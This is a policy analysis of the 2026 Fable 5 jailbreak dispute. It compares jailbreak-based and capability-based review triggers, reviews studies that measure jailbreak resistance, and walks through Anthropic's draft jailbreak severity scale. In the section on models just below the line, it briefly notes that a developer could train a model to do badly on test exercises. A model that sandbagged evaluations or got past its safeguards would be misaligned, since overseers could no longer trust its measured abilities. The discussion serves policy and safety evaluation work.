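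The argument also does not rule out a test of degree. Two models may both have jailbreaks, but one may take experts weeks to break while the other can be broken with a prompt copied from a web forum. The jailbreaks may differ just as much in how much they help the user. A government could stop only those models whose jailbreaks take little effort and substantially help attackers. CNAS thinks jailbreaks should surprise nobody, but it wants officials to judge each one by how much risk it poses. Anthropic's complaint was already partly about degree, since the company stressed that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no uplift specific to Mythos.

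Sacks's argument applies only to models too dangerous to release without safeguards. Anthropic's warning that the standard would halt all new deployments is therefore too broad a reply to him, though it becomes more accurate as more new models reach Mythos's level.

Sacks's rule stops a model if it is both too dangerous to release without safeguards and possible to jailbreak. The critics say that every model can be jailbroken. If so, the jailbreak condition makes no difference to which models the rule stops. The rule then reduces to a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a duty such as government review begins.

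Critics who want review to begin at a named capability can welcome that result, but it is awkward for Anthropic. Under Sacks's rule, the government should stop every model that is both dangerous and jailbreakable. If every model is jailbreakable, then no developer may release a dangerous model, however good its guardrails are. Fable 5 was a dangerous model released behind guardrails, so the premise meant to defend it would keep it off the market permanently.

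### Can a dangerous model be released behind guardrails?

Moussouris avoids the difficulty by arguing that the danger comes from the bugs rather than the models, and that the bugs remain even when guardrails make them harder to find. If she is right, no model is too dangerous to release because of its hacking ability, and neither a jailbreak nor a capability threshold should stop a release. But her argument depends on defenders fixing bugs before attackers use them.

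Figures from Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, give some reason for doubt. He writes that the Firefox team fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview. By late May, however, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, about 6%. Some of the disclosures were presumably recent, and Krikorian notes that most were not working exploits. Still, he says there are too few people to sort and patch the flaws. Wider access to a model that finds more flaws would not by itself solve that problem.

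Other critics accept the danger but argue that withholding one company's model does little to reduce it. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Schneier predicts that other models will match Mythos and Fable within months, and that open-source models will follow slightly later. Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the consulting firm TPO Group, suspects that some competitors already have similar abilities and are holding them back. On this view, releasing a model behind guardrails gives defenders a useful tool during the short time before comparable models become available anyway.

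The evidence that rivals had caught up by June was mixed. The open letter described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media, which is hard to reconcile with Stamos's remark about attack chains. Krikorian cites a UK AISI simulation of a multi-step attack that GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. That difference is too small to rank the models, but it suggests that Mythos Preview's lead was narrower than Stamos implied. Krikorian concedes that the result does not prove parity and that an export control can gain some time. If gaining time is worthwhile, guardrails that slow attackers down also have some value.

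Anthropic's reply is the most convincing, and it depends on treating vulnerability to jailbreaks as a matter of degree. The company wrote on June 12 that its layers of defence made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". If those layers work as intended, a model that would be dangerous without safeguards can be acceptable with them, even though a jailbreak exists. A test that covers only dangerous models that are easily jailbroken would then apply to fewer models than a test that covers all dangerous ones.

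This reply justifies the guarded release but makes the quality of the guardrails important again. Anthropic defends the release of Fable 5 by the strength of its safeguards, so it cannot treat every failure of them as irrelevant, and it has promised to begin deploying mitigations at once for the worst jailbreaks. If monitoring failed to catch an easy universal jailbreak, the public would have something close to Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's own account would be too dangerous.

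## The case for a capability threshold

Supporters of a capability threshold would begin a review when a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, whether or not anyone has jailbroken it. Testers would measure that ability with the safeguards switched off, because otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards too. Testers who left Fable 5's classifiers on, for example, would have scored it about the same as Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, they can estimate what someone who jailbroke or stole the model could do with it.

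A capability threshold distinguishes between models, which a yes-or-no jailbreak rule can't do. Some models score above a given level on hacking tests and others score below it. As the technology improves, more models will exceed any fixed level, but officials can still apply the same rule to every company.

Government reviewers can also apply a capability threshold before release. Jailbreaks tend to turn up once many people are looking for them, and Amazon's researchers found theirs after Fable 5 had launched. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability, with some error, while the developer still controls every copy. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the administration's June 2 executive order on these grounds. It argues that any workable mandatory regime would need a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the order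 began to build one.

The other advantage of a capability threshold is that it doesn't discourage developers from looking for jailbreaks. Jailbreak reports don't change a model's score with the safeguards off, so Anthropic could run its programme on HackerOne without making a review more likely. A threshold can discourage thorough capability testing, though, because a developer that works hard to find out what its model can do will record higher scores than one that runs a few quick tests. Governments can reduce that problem by running the tests themselves.

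### The bar that Mythos set

Officials held a version of this position even while acting on a jailbreak. One official told Axios that other companies' models had not passed the Mythos bar. The purpose of reviewing any model that did, the official said, was to ensure that the government's national security apparatus was "hardened enough".

On that reasoning, a review gives the government time to strengthen its own systems before attackers get a new tool. The developer's safeguards matter less, because officials are preparing for the capability to spread regardless. A jailbreak would be a poor trigger because it might come long after preparation should have started.

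The concern also predated the dispute over Fable 5. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described a plan in early May to have officials check new models before release, based on Britain's approach. It noted that other models would soon match Mythos and that their developers might be less cautious. Anthropic had chosen to keep Mythos Preview from the public. A capability threshold would also cover a company that preferred to release such a model immediately.

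The June case can't show whether officials would have acted on capability alone. Officials said only Anthropic had a model at Mythos level, so a capability trigger and a jailbreak trigger would both have applied to the same company. But a working capability threshold would have started the review before Fable 5 launched on June 9. President Trump had ordered agencies to set one only a week before the launch.

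### The June 2 executive order

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination and must consult several others, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks.

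This is a narrow capability trigger. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen. Section 3 does not mention jailbreaks or safeguards, and it leaves open whether testers should switch the safeguards off.

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

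The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before a public release. Under that rule, officials would have seen Mythos Preview before Project Glasswing began in April, two months before the public got Fable 5. R&D World (2026) reports that the window was shortened from 90 days.

No developer has to take part, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) raises nearly the opposite concern, that developers can't really decline. It treats the export controls on Anthropic,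 imposed ten days after Trump signed the order, as an implicit threat to every other company. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The two warnings probably apply to different companies, since a large developer with a lot to lose will take part, while a smaller or more defiant one may stay out.

### What officials have settled

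The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. People briefed at the White House gave the fullest account of the definition to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

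The White House did not publish the document. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still confidential in September, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had already submitted its Astra model for review. On October 13, Conner (2026) listed which models are covered among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. The deadlines the White House announced on December 3, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), belong to a separate accord with six companies on internal controls and audits. As of early December 2026, the public had a second-hand outline of the definition and no threshold. The National Security Agency may have chosen a benchmark, but if so it is classified.

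One difference between the reported definition and a pure capability threshold is the phrase "state-of-the-art", which compares a model with its rivals. The Center for American Progress calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark" for the same reason. Suppose a second company matches Mythos in a year, when the leading models are well ahead of it. The new model would be as able to break into a bank as Mythos was in April, but it might not count as state of the art. Leaving it out makes some sense, because attackers could already get that ability elsewhere. However, a government that wanted to know who could supply the ability would still want to review the model.

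The other is the exemption for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. According to Axios' sources, the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. This is hard to reconcile with a concern about what models can do, because users can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing, and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back. AFP, in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, suggests the aim was to keep the United States competitive with China, where several leading developers release open models. That is an argument about industrial policy, and it doesn't make an open model at Mythos level any less dangerous.

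Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that officials also told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A launch-ready model normally includes its safeguards, so officials could examine those too, but they would need a version without them to measure the model's underlying ability.

### Levels of danger

With a single threshold, a government can sort models into only two categories, but many developers already use several. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a set of capability thresholds, the points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protections.

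Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for hacking. A model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is rated Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when told only the goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, since it could do damage from inside the company.

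These definitions describe what an attacker could accomplish, which is more informative than a comparison with Mythos. If Stamos is right that the Mythos models could carry out whole break-ins by themselves, they would seem to rate High or above. But OpenAI still decides what counts as "reasonably" well defended when it assesses its own products.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal dated November 17, 2026, would have the government write a public scale of hazard levels within six months. The standards agency NIST would do this jointly with the Energy Department's national laboratories and defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The proposal bases it on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories.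 A biosafety level sets the protections a laboratory needs for the dangerous germs it handles, and an AI hazard level would set the protections needed for a model. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that these were in place.

In this design, a model's capabilities determine the level of protection required, and the developer meets it if the safeguards are good enough. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, takes a similar approach. NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify the safeguards before release. Developers would also have to report failures of critical safeguards. This would presumably include serious jailbreaks, but the model would already be under supervision when the developer reported one.

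### Compute, spending and revenue

Dangerous ability is hard to measure, so most laws and bills use something easier to count. The table compares the June 2 order with other designs. CNA reported the figures for a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent to officials in May 2026. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers Anthropic's draft bill.

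| Law or proposal | What it covers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified level of cyber ability | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| ARI's May 2026 letter | Developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI | A security review, which a company must pass to be eligible for government contracts |
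| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Mandatory Energy Department testing before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Risk testing, public safety plans and regular outside evaluation |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting |
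| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Incident reports and, for the larger developers, a published safety framework |

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as part of a harmonised approach among the states.

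A threshold based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and an inspector can check it against records. It also covers large models with dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. But it covers large models that are bad at hacking too, and misses smaller ones that become dangerous through better data or training methods. A developer can also make a model much more capable after training, by giving it tools or more time to work on a problem, without adding to its training compute.

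The mismatch may be small for now. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that a small model can't yet find security flaws on its own. If that changed, he said, the June 2 order would cover small models too, because its trigger is cyber ability. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold would not change automatically. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

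A spending threshold covers a well-funded start-up before it has any customers, but misses a group that cheaply adapts someone else's model for hacking. *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI-related development spending. If two companies trained identical models, the one that spent more on protecting and testing its model would be first to cross a threshold based on that total.

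Revenue is the least informative measure of danger. A revenue threshold picks out companies that can afford to comply and probably have many users, which is a good reason to give them the paperwork. But nobody could tell from Anthropic's revenue when its models became good at breaking into computers, and a laboratory funded by investors could build a Mythos-level model while earning almost nothing.

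These lines work better for deciding which companies must submit to testing than which models need a review. ARI's May letter uses them this way. A company's size would bring it into the scheme, and officials would then vet its upcoming models for cyberattack and weapons abilities. ARI's later blueprint, *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), relies more on supervising the developer. It would set binding federal standards for each company's safety framework and have government examiners check compliance. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's blueprint likewise makes testing by CAISI mandatory for the most capable models but gives CAISI no power to approve or block a release.

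### Defensive tools caught by the line

The same hacking skills serve both attack and defence, so a hacking test will also identify the models that are most useful for defence. R&D World reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Across about 50 partners, the model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Moussouris told Axios that all AI models must be able to help defenders this way, or defence won't keep up with attack.

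Supporters of a threshold can reply that a trigger only starts a review, and that defenders can have access while the public waits. Trump's order makes some provision for such access. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

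The order's timetable weakens that reply. The government's 30-day review comes before the release to trusted partners, so most defenders would have to wait too. One tracker cited by R&D World put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, so a month is a large part of a model's time at the frontier. Axios' sources said the developer's own employees would also have only limited access during the review, which could prevent the company from using the model to fix its own software.

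Officials could prevent much of this harm by giving vetted defenders access from the first day of the review. A 30-day delay would still harm everyone else, but the harm would be limited. The objection becomes much more serious if the review can go on indefinitely, as the June shutdown threatened to do.

### A benchmark that developers can't see

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that officials would classify the benchmark because adversaries who studied it might work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Semafor's *View* adds that a government would want to keep early knowledge of a model's hacking ability private anyway, because it could be valuable for both offence and defence.

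But a company can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know. Hickok points out that even a model's developers may not learn how officials judged it if they lack security clearance. Under the order, officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a developer may ask about a particular model. hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* observes that this makes contact with the government the only way to find out whether a model is covered. Large companies that already talk to officials every week can manage that. It is harder for a small company, which may have to decide whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on a model before anyone can tell it what the government will want.

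De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that officials publish which automated hacking abilities trigger a review but classify the tests for them. Export rules, she writes, have for decades stated how long an encryption key or how fast a computer must be before controls apply, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for public criteria naming the hacking abilities that trigger a review, and for the government to state how severe a flaw must be to count as a national security emergency and how a company can appeal.

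The comparison with encryption is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of a key and knows it exactly. A developer can learn how well its model hacks only by testing it, and two competent testers may get different results. Even so, a published threshold such as "can break into a defended company network without human help" would let a developer run its own trials and estimate whether its model met it, while revealing little to an adversary. There is therefore a much stronger case for classifying the test exercises than for hiding the threshold.

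The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted by thezvi, warned that classified testing could become a mandatory licensing system in practice. He preferred mostly unclassified tests run by CAISI, a civilian body. Companies and outside experts could challenge a mistaken result more easily if they could see how testers reached it.

### Models just below the line

Publishing the threshold makes it easier for a developer to aim just below it. The Congressional Research Service's warning about narrow criteria applies, because a developer might train a model that falls below the threshold on the named skill but is dangerous in other ways.

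Some of this would be harmless or even welcome. If a company deliberately made its model worse at breaking into networks so that it could release the model sooner, the threshold would have reduced the danger without a review. The problem is a model that scores low but still has the ability. A developer could train a model to do badly on familiar test exercises, or test it without the tools that a real attacker would use. Secret exercises make it harder to train a model to do badly on them, which is another reason to classify them. Government testers can deal with missing tools by trying seriously to get the best performance out of the model, and by testing it again when the developer adds tools.

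A hazard scale with several levels also gives developers less reason to lower a model's score slightly to get under a threshold. Trump's order has a single threshold, so a model just below it avoids review entirely. On a hazard scale, the developer of that model would still have to provide the protections required at the next level down.

Releasing a model's weights is a much easier way to avoid review than weakening the model, because the framework as reported doesn't cover open models. Fortune notes that the exclusion could benefit companies trying to catch up with the leaders. It also removes one reason to hesitate for a company already inclined to publish its weights, a step nobody can reverse. Few developers, though, would give away their best model merely to avoid a month's voluntary review.

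## Whether resistance to jailbreaks can be measured

Even if every model can be jailbroken, a government could stop only the least resistant ones, provided testers can grade resistance reliably. Testing laboratories already grade safes this way. Because an expert can eventually open any safe, the laboratories rate each design by how many minutes it withstands a skilled attack with specified tools.

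Testers of AI models have tried to grade both the effort it takes to find a jailbreak and the harm it could do. The June dispute was mostly about harm, but Anthropic's defence of releasing Fable 5 at all depended on effort, because the company had said its safeguards would make serious jailbreaks slow and costly to find.

### Hours of expert work

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about UK AISI's testing, describes two years of attacks on models from most frontier developers. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, which he defines as ones that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, not just get a single offensive answer. The team records how long its own experts take to find one.

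The AI Security Institute's team jailbroke every model it tried, but one model took about 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

The 40-fold figure compares only two models, so it is not an industry average. The 10-minute result came from a public attack that the team already knew, which means part of the difference depends on whether an old attack still worked. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

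The time also varied with what the testers asked for. They needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological weapons, but only about 10 minutes to get it to comply with other harmful requests. Results for the latest models also varied between developers, with some models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. According to a summary published with the talk, models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A single grade for a whole model would hide the differences between types of request. A government worried about hacking needs a result for hacking, and it can't assume that a developer with strong biological safeguards has equally strong cyber ones.

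Davies attributes the improvement to developers' targeted investment rather than to more capable models. His evidence is a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, in which people attacked many models in a range of situations. UK AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Davies reports an R² of 0.097 in his summary.

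R² measures how well a straight line drawn through a set of points fits them:

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line ÷ squared distances from the average)

R² ranges from 0, when the line predicts resistance no better than the average does, to 1, when every model lies exactly on the line. Here it was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. The rest came from other factors, including chance. The correlation is about 0.31, so the more capable models tended to resist slightly better.

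GPQA doesn't test hacking, and Davies calls it a flawed benchmark, so another measure of ability might predict resistance better. Still, the result is a good reason to test ability and safeguards separately, because developers can't count on safeguards improving by themselves as models get smarter. Anthropic seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards.

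By 2026, jailbreaks were not obviously taking longer to find. In April, UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in under six hours, about as long as it had taken to jailbreak the more resistant model in Davies's comparison. But in February UK AISI had also developed a stronger way of attacking closed models, which CNAS says made jailbreaks easier to find. GPT-5.5 may therefore have had better safeguards than the older model but faced better attacks. Davies had described the same pattern, saying his team built more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their defences. Testers can try old jailbreaks on new models, but the results tell them little about what a current attacker can do.

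### Counting attempts and costs

Other testers avoid some of these problems by running the same attacks against many models. For each of 54 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. On the chemical test, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

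Both rates look low until an attacker tries again. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers can close accounts that keep trying. An average can also hide one attack that works nearly every time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

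MLCommons, which runs shared benchmarks, measures a model's "Resilience Gap," the drop in its safety performance under attack. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in normal use. The gap can help a developer improve a product, but it would be a poor basis for a shutdown. A model that freely answers dangerous requests in normal use could have a small gap because its safety performance is already poor.

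The test most relevant to the June dispute came from FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models for developers before release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on July 29, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against these two models. The same attacks produced none against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

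This is strong evidence that testers can tell models apart by their resistance, even if all of them can be jailbroken in principle. It is also awkward for the administration, since Commerce had shut down one of the two models that resisted jailbreaking. Fable 5 had an extra classifier by then, but Anthropic had added it to catch one technique, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### What testers found in Fable 5

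According to Anthropic, government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before launch and found no universal jailbreak. On June 30 Anthropic said that there was still none, that experts were continuing to look, and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor.

"No universal jailbreak" is a narrower claim than it sounds. CNAS, citing Anthropic's launch document for the model, reports that UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, and within days extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts over many steps. CNAS does not say how many kinds of task this covered. The extended jailbreak could come close to universal under Davies's definition, which concerns harmful processes that take many exchanges, but it evidently did not qualify under Anthropic's, which requires a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anyone using "universal" as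 a legal threshold would first have to settle which definition applies.

CAISI also tested the safeguards. Its praise for them is public only through Anthropic and included no figure or comparison. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general judgement to CAISI.

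At least one person has claimed to have done better than the official testers. Resilient Cyber mentions an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hobbyist. Neither Anthropic nor an independent tester appears to have confirmed a universal jailbreak of the model by early December 2026. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so people had less reason to keep attacking Fable 5.

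The number of reported bypasses is a particularly bad guide to Fable 5's resistance because its classifiers have a safety margin that blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic made this margin wider than in any earlier launch. Getting past a block on a harmless request adds to the count, so a wider margin can increase the number of jailbreaks while making the dangerous behaviours harder to reach. A tester has to record what a bypass unlocked as well as whether it worked.

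### When testers find nothing

A team that breaks a model in six hours has set an upper limit on the effort required, because people with the same skills and tools can do it in that time and may need less if they are luckier. If a team gives up after 1,000 hours, it has set only a lower limit on the time it would have needed itself, which might be 1,001 hours or a million, and a different team might find the jailbreak in an afternoon.

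In January 2026, according to CNAS, testers spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on an earlier version of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials with no success, the true success rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that gives less than one success in 66,000 attempts. But the calculation assumes that future attackers will make the same sort of attempts as the testers, and UK AISI's new attack appeared the next month.

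GPT-5.6 Sol is a still clearer example. It was one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's July test. On August 3, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that a universal jailbreak had got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and presumably saw no contradiction, because his organisation had used a fixed set of attacks and somebody else had used a different one.

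Despite this limitation, a government can write a rule that a model fails if an agreed team jailbreaks it within an agreed budget of time and money. Each test would have a definite result, and two models could be tested on equal terms. A pass would show only that the model withstood the attacks known on that date, so officials would need to repeat the test as attacks improved.

### Anthropic's severity scale

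Officials can't use a test of effort to judge how worried to be about a jailbreak that somebody has already found. Researchers noticed the lack of a standard well before the Fable 5 dispute. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that jailbreak researchers each devised their own tests, often with vague or unanswerable questions, and tended to overstate how useful a poor answer would be to someone with bad intentions. A jailbroken model may agree to help but then produce nonsense that is of no use to the user.

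In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 goes to output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, if misuse would have severe consequences. If only some of the output works and an expert has to pick it out, the score falls.
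- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack. The skill in question is skill at using language models, because capability gain already covers skill at hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

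The grader checks capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, which Anthropic calls informational. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: 1 is low, 2 medium, 3 high and 4 critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Graders may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer can't fix the weakness soon; or the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

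Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the examples at either end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disabled a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack would be level 4, while a basic database attack of the sort found in common tutorials would be level 0.

### The same output at two dates

One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in logging software that a huge number of companies had built into their systems. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool or model could do. The jailbreak therefore scores high on capability gain.

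Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated level 0. The model did the same thing in both cases, and only the other available tools had changed.

Anthropic built the same comparison into Fable 5's classifiers. It treats requests to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find as high-risk, and wants the classifiers to block them. As other models improve, the same request can become low-risk even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

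### Scoring Amazon's finding

Anthropic called Amazon's technique minor but gave no scores in its June 30 account. The table applies the draft scale to what is publicly known. Entries marked "estimate" are unofficial judgements based on public accounts.

| Axis | Public evidence | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models could find the same flaws, and all eight models tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration | Zero | Follows from Anthropic's tests, if they are right |
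| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but nobody has shown publicly that it unlocked other stages of an attack | Low | Estimate |
| Ease of weaponisation | The prompting was simple, but the researchers did several steps by hand | Medium | Estimate |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but others could easily have thought of it | Zero or high | Estimate |

The discoverability score is uncertain because on June 12 the technique qualified for both the lowest and the highest score. A trusted reporter was keeping it confidential, which earns a 0. But it was also so easy to find that it might as well have been public, and Anthropic gives full marks for that. The company would have to say which criterion takes precedence.

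If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever the estimates for the other axes, and the order would look like a serious overreaction. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is otherwise suspicious of the company but agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, though Techzine admits that it knows few of the details.

The capability gain score of zero could be wrong, however, because Anthropic's tests covered only the material in Amazon's report and not the harder targets in thezvi's proposed experiment. If the technique also worked on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, capability gain would be above zero and the other scores would count.

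### A capability test inside the score

To score capability gain, a grader has to know what the jailbroken model and other available tools can do. The severity scale therefore includes a measurement of capability. A government that used it would still have to do the difficult work of testing how well models hack.

The scale also prevents a jailbreak of an ordinary model from counting as severe. If a model is no better at hacking than its freely available rivals, even a universal jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have, so the grader scores it zero. A rule that triggered review at level 3 would in practice cover only models with some unusual ability. Unlike a pure capability threshold, it would not cover a capable model until someone found a severe enough jailbreak.

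0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks without any such comparison. It gives a higher score to a technique that works on more models and more vendors' products, and to one that a user can easily adapt to new subjects. These scores suit a company deciding which techniques to block first. But a government deciding whether to take a model offline mainly needs to know whether a jailbreak yields more than people could find elsewhere, and a technique that works on ten models could still yield only what a search engine would.

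The scale CNAS proposed four days before the controls ended also takes into account what is already available. Officials would judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked material is given what people can already get, how many people could obtain the technique, and whether the jailbreak lasts through a long task or only a single exchange. A jailbreak that fails after one answer is of little use for breaking into a network step by step. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for how long a jailbreak lasts, although UK AISI's work on Fable 5 suggests it matters.

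### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but object that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria. A developer wants to be able to say that its model withstood outside testers, so it has a reason to call a finding minor. They write that a jailbreak in one developer's top category might barely interest another developer. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that companies will have trouble persuading others to trust the scale if they maintain it for their own models.

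Anthropic can answer part of this by pointing out that it published the draft, asked for criticism and opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can use the channel without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may publish a finding after agreeing the timing with the company. The floor rule also stops a developer from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one.

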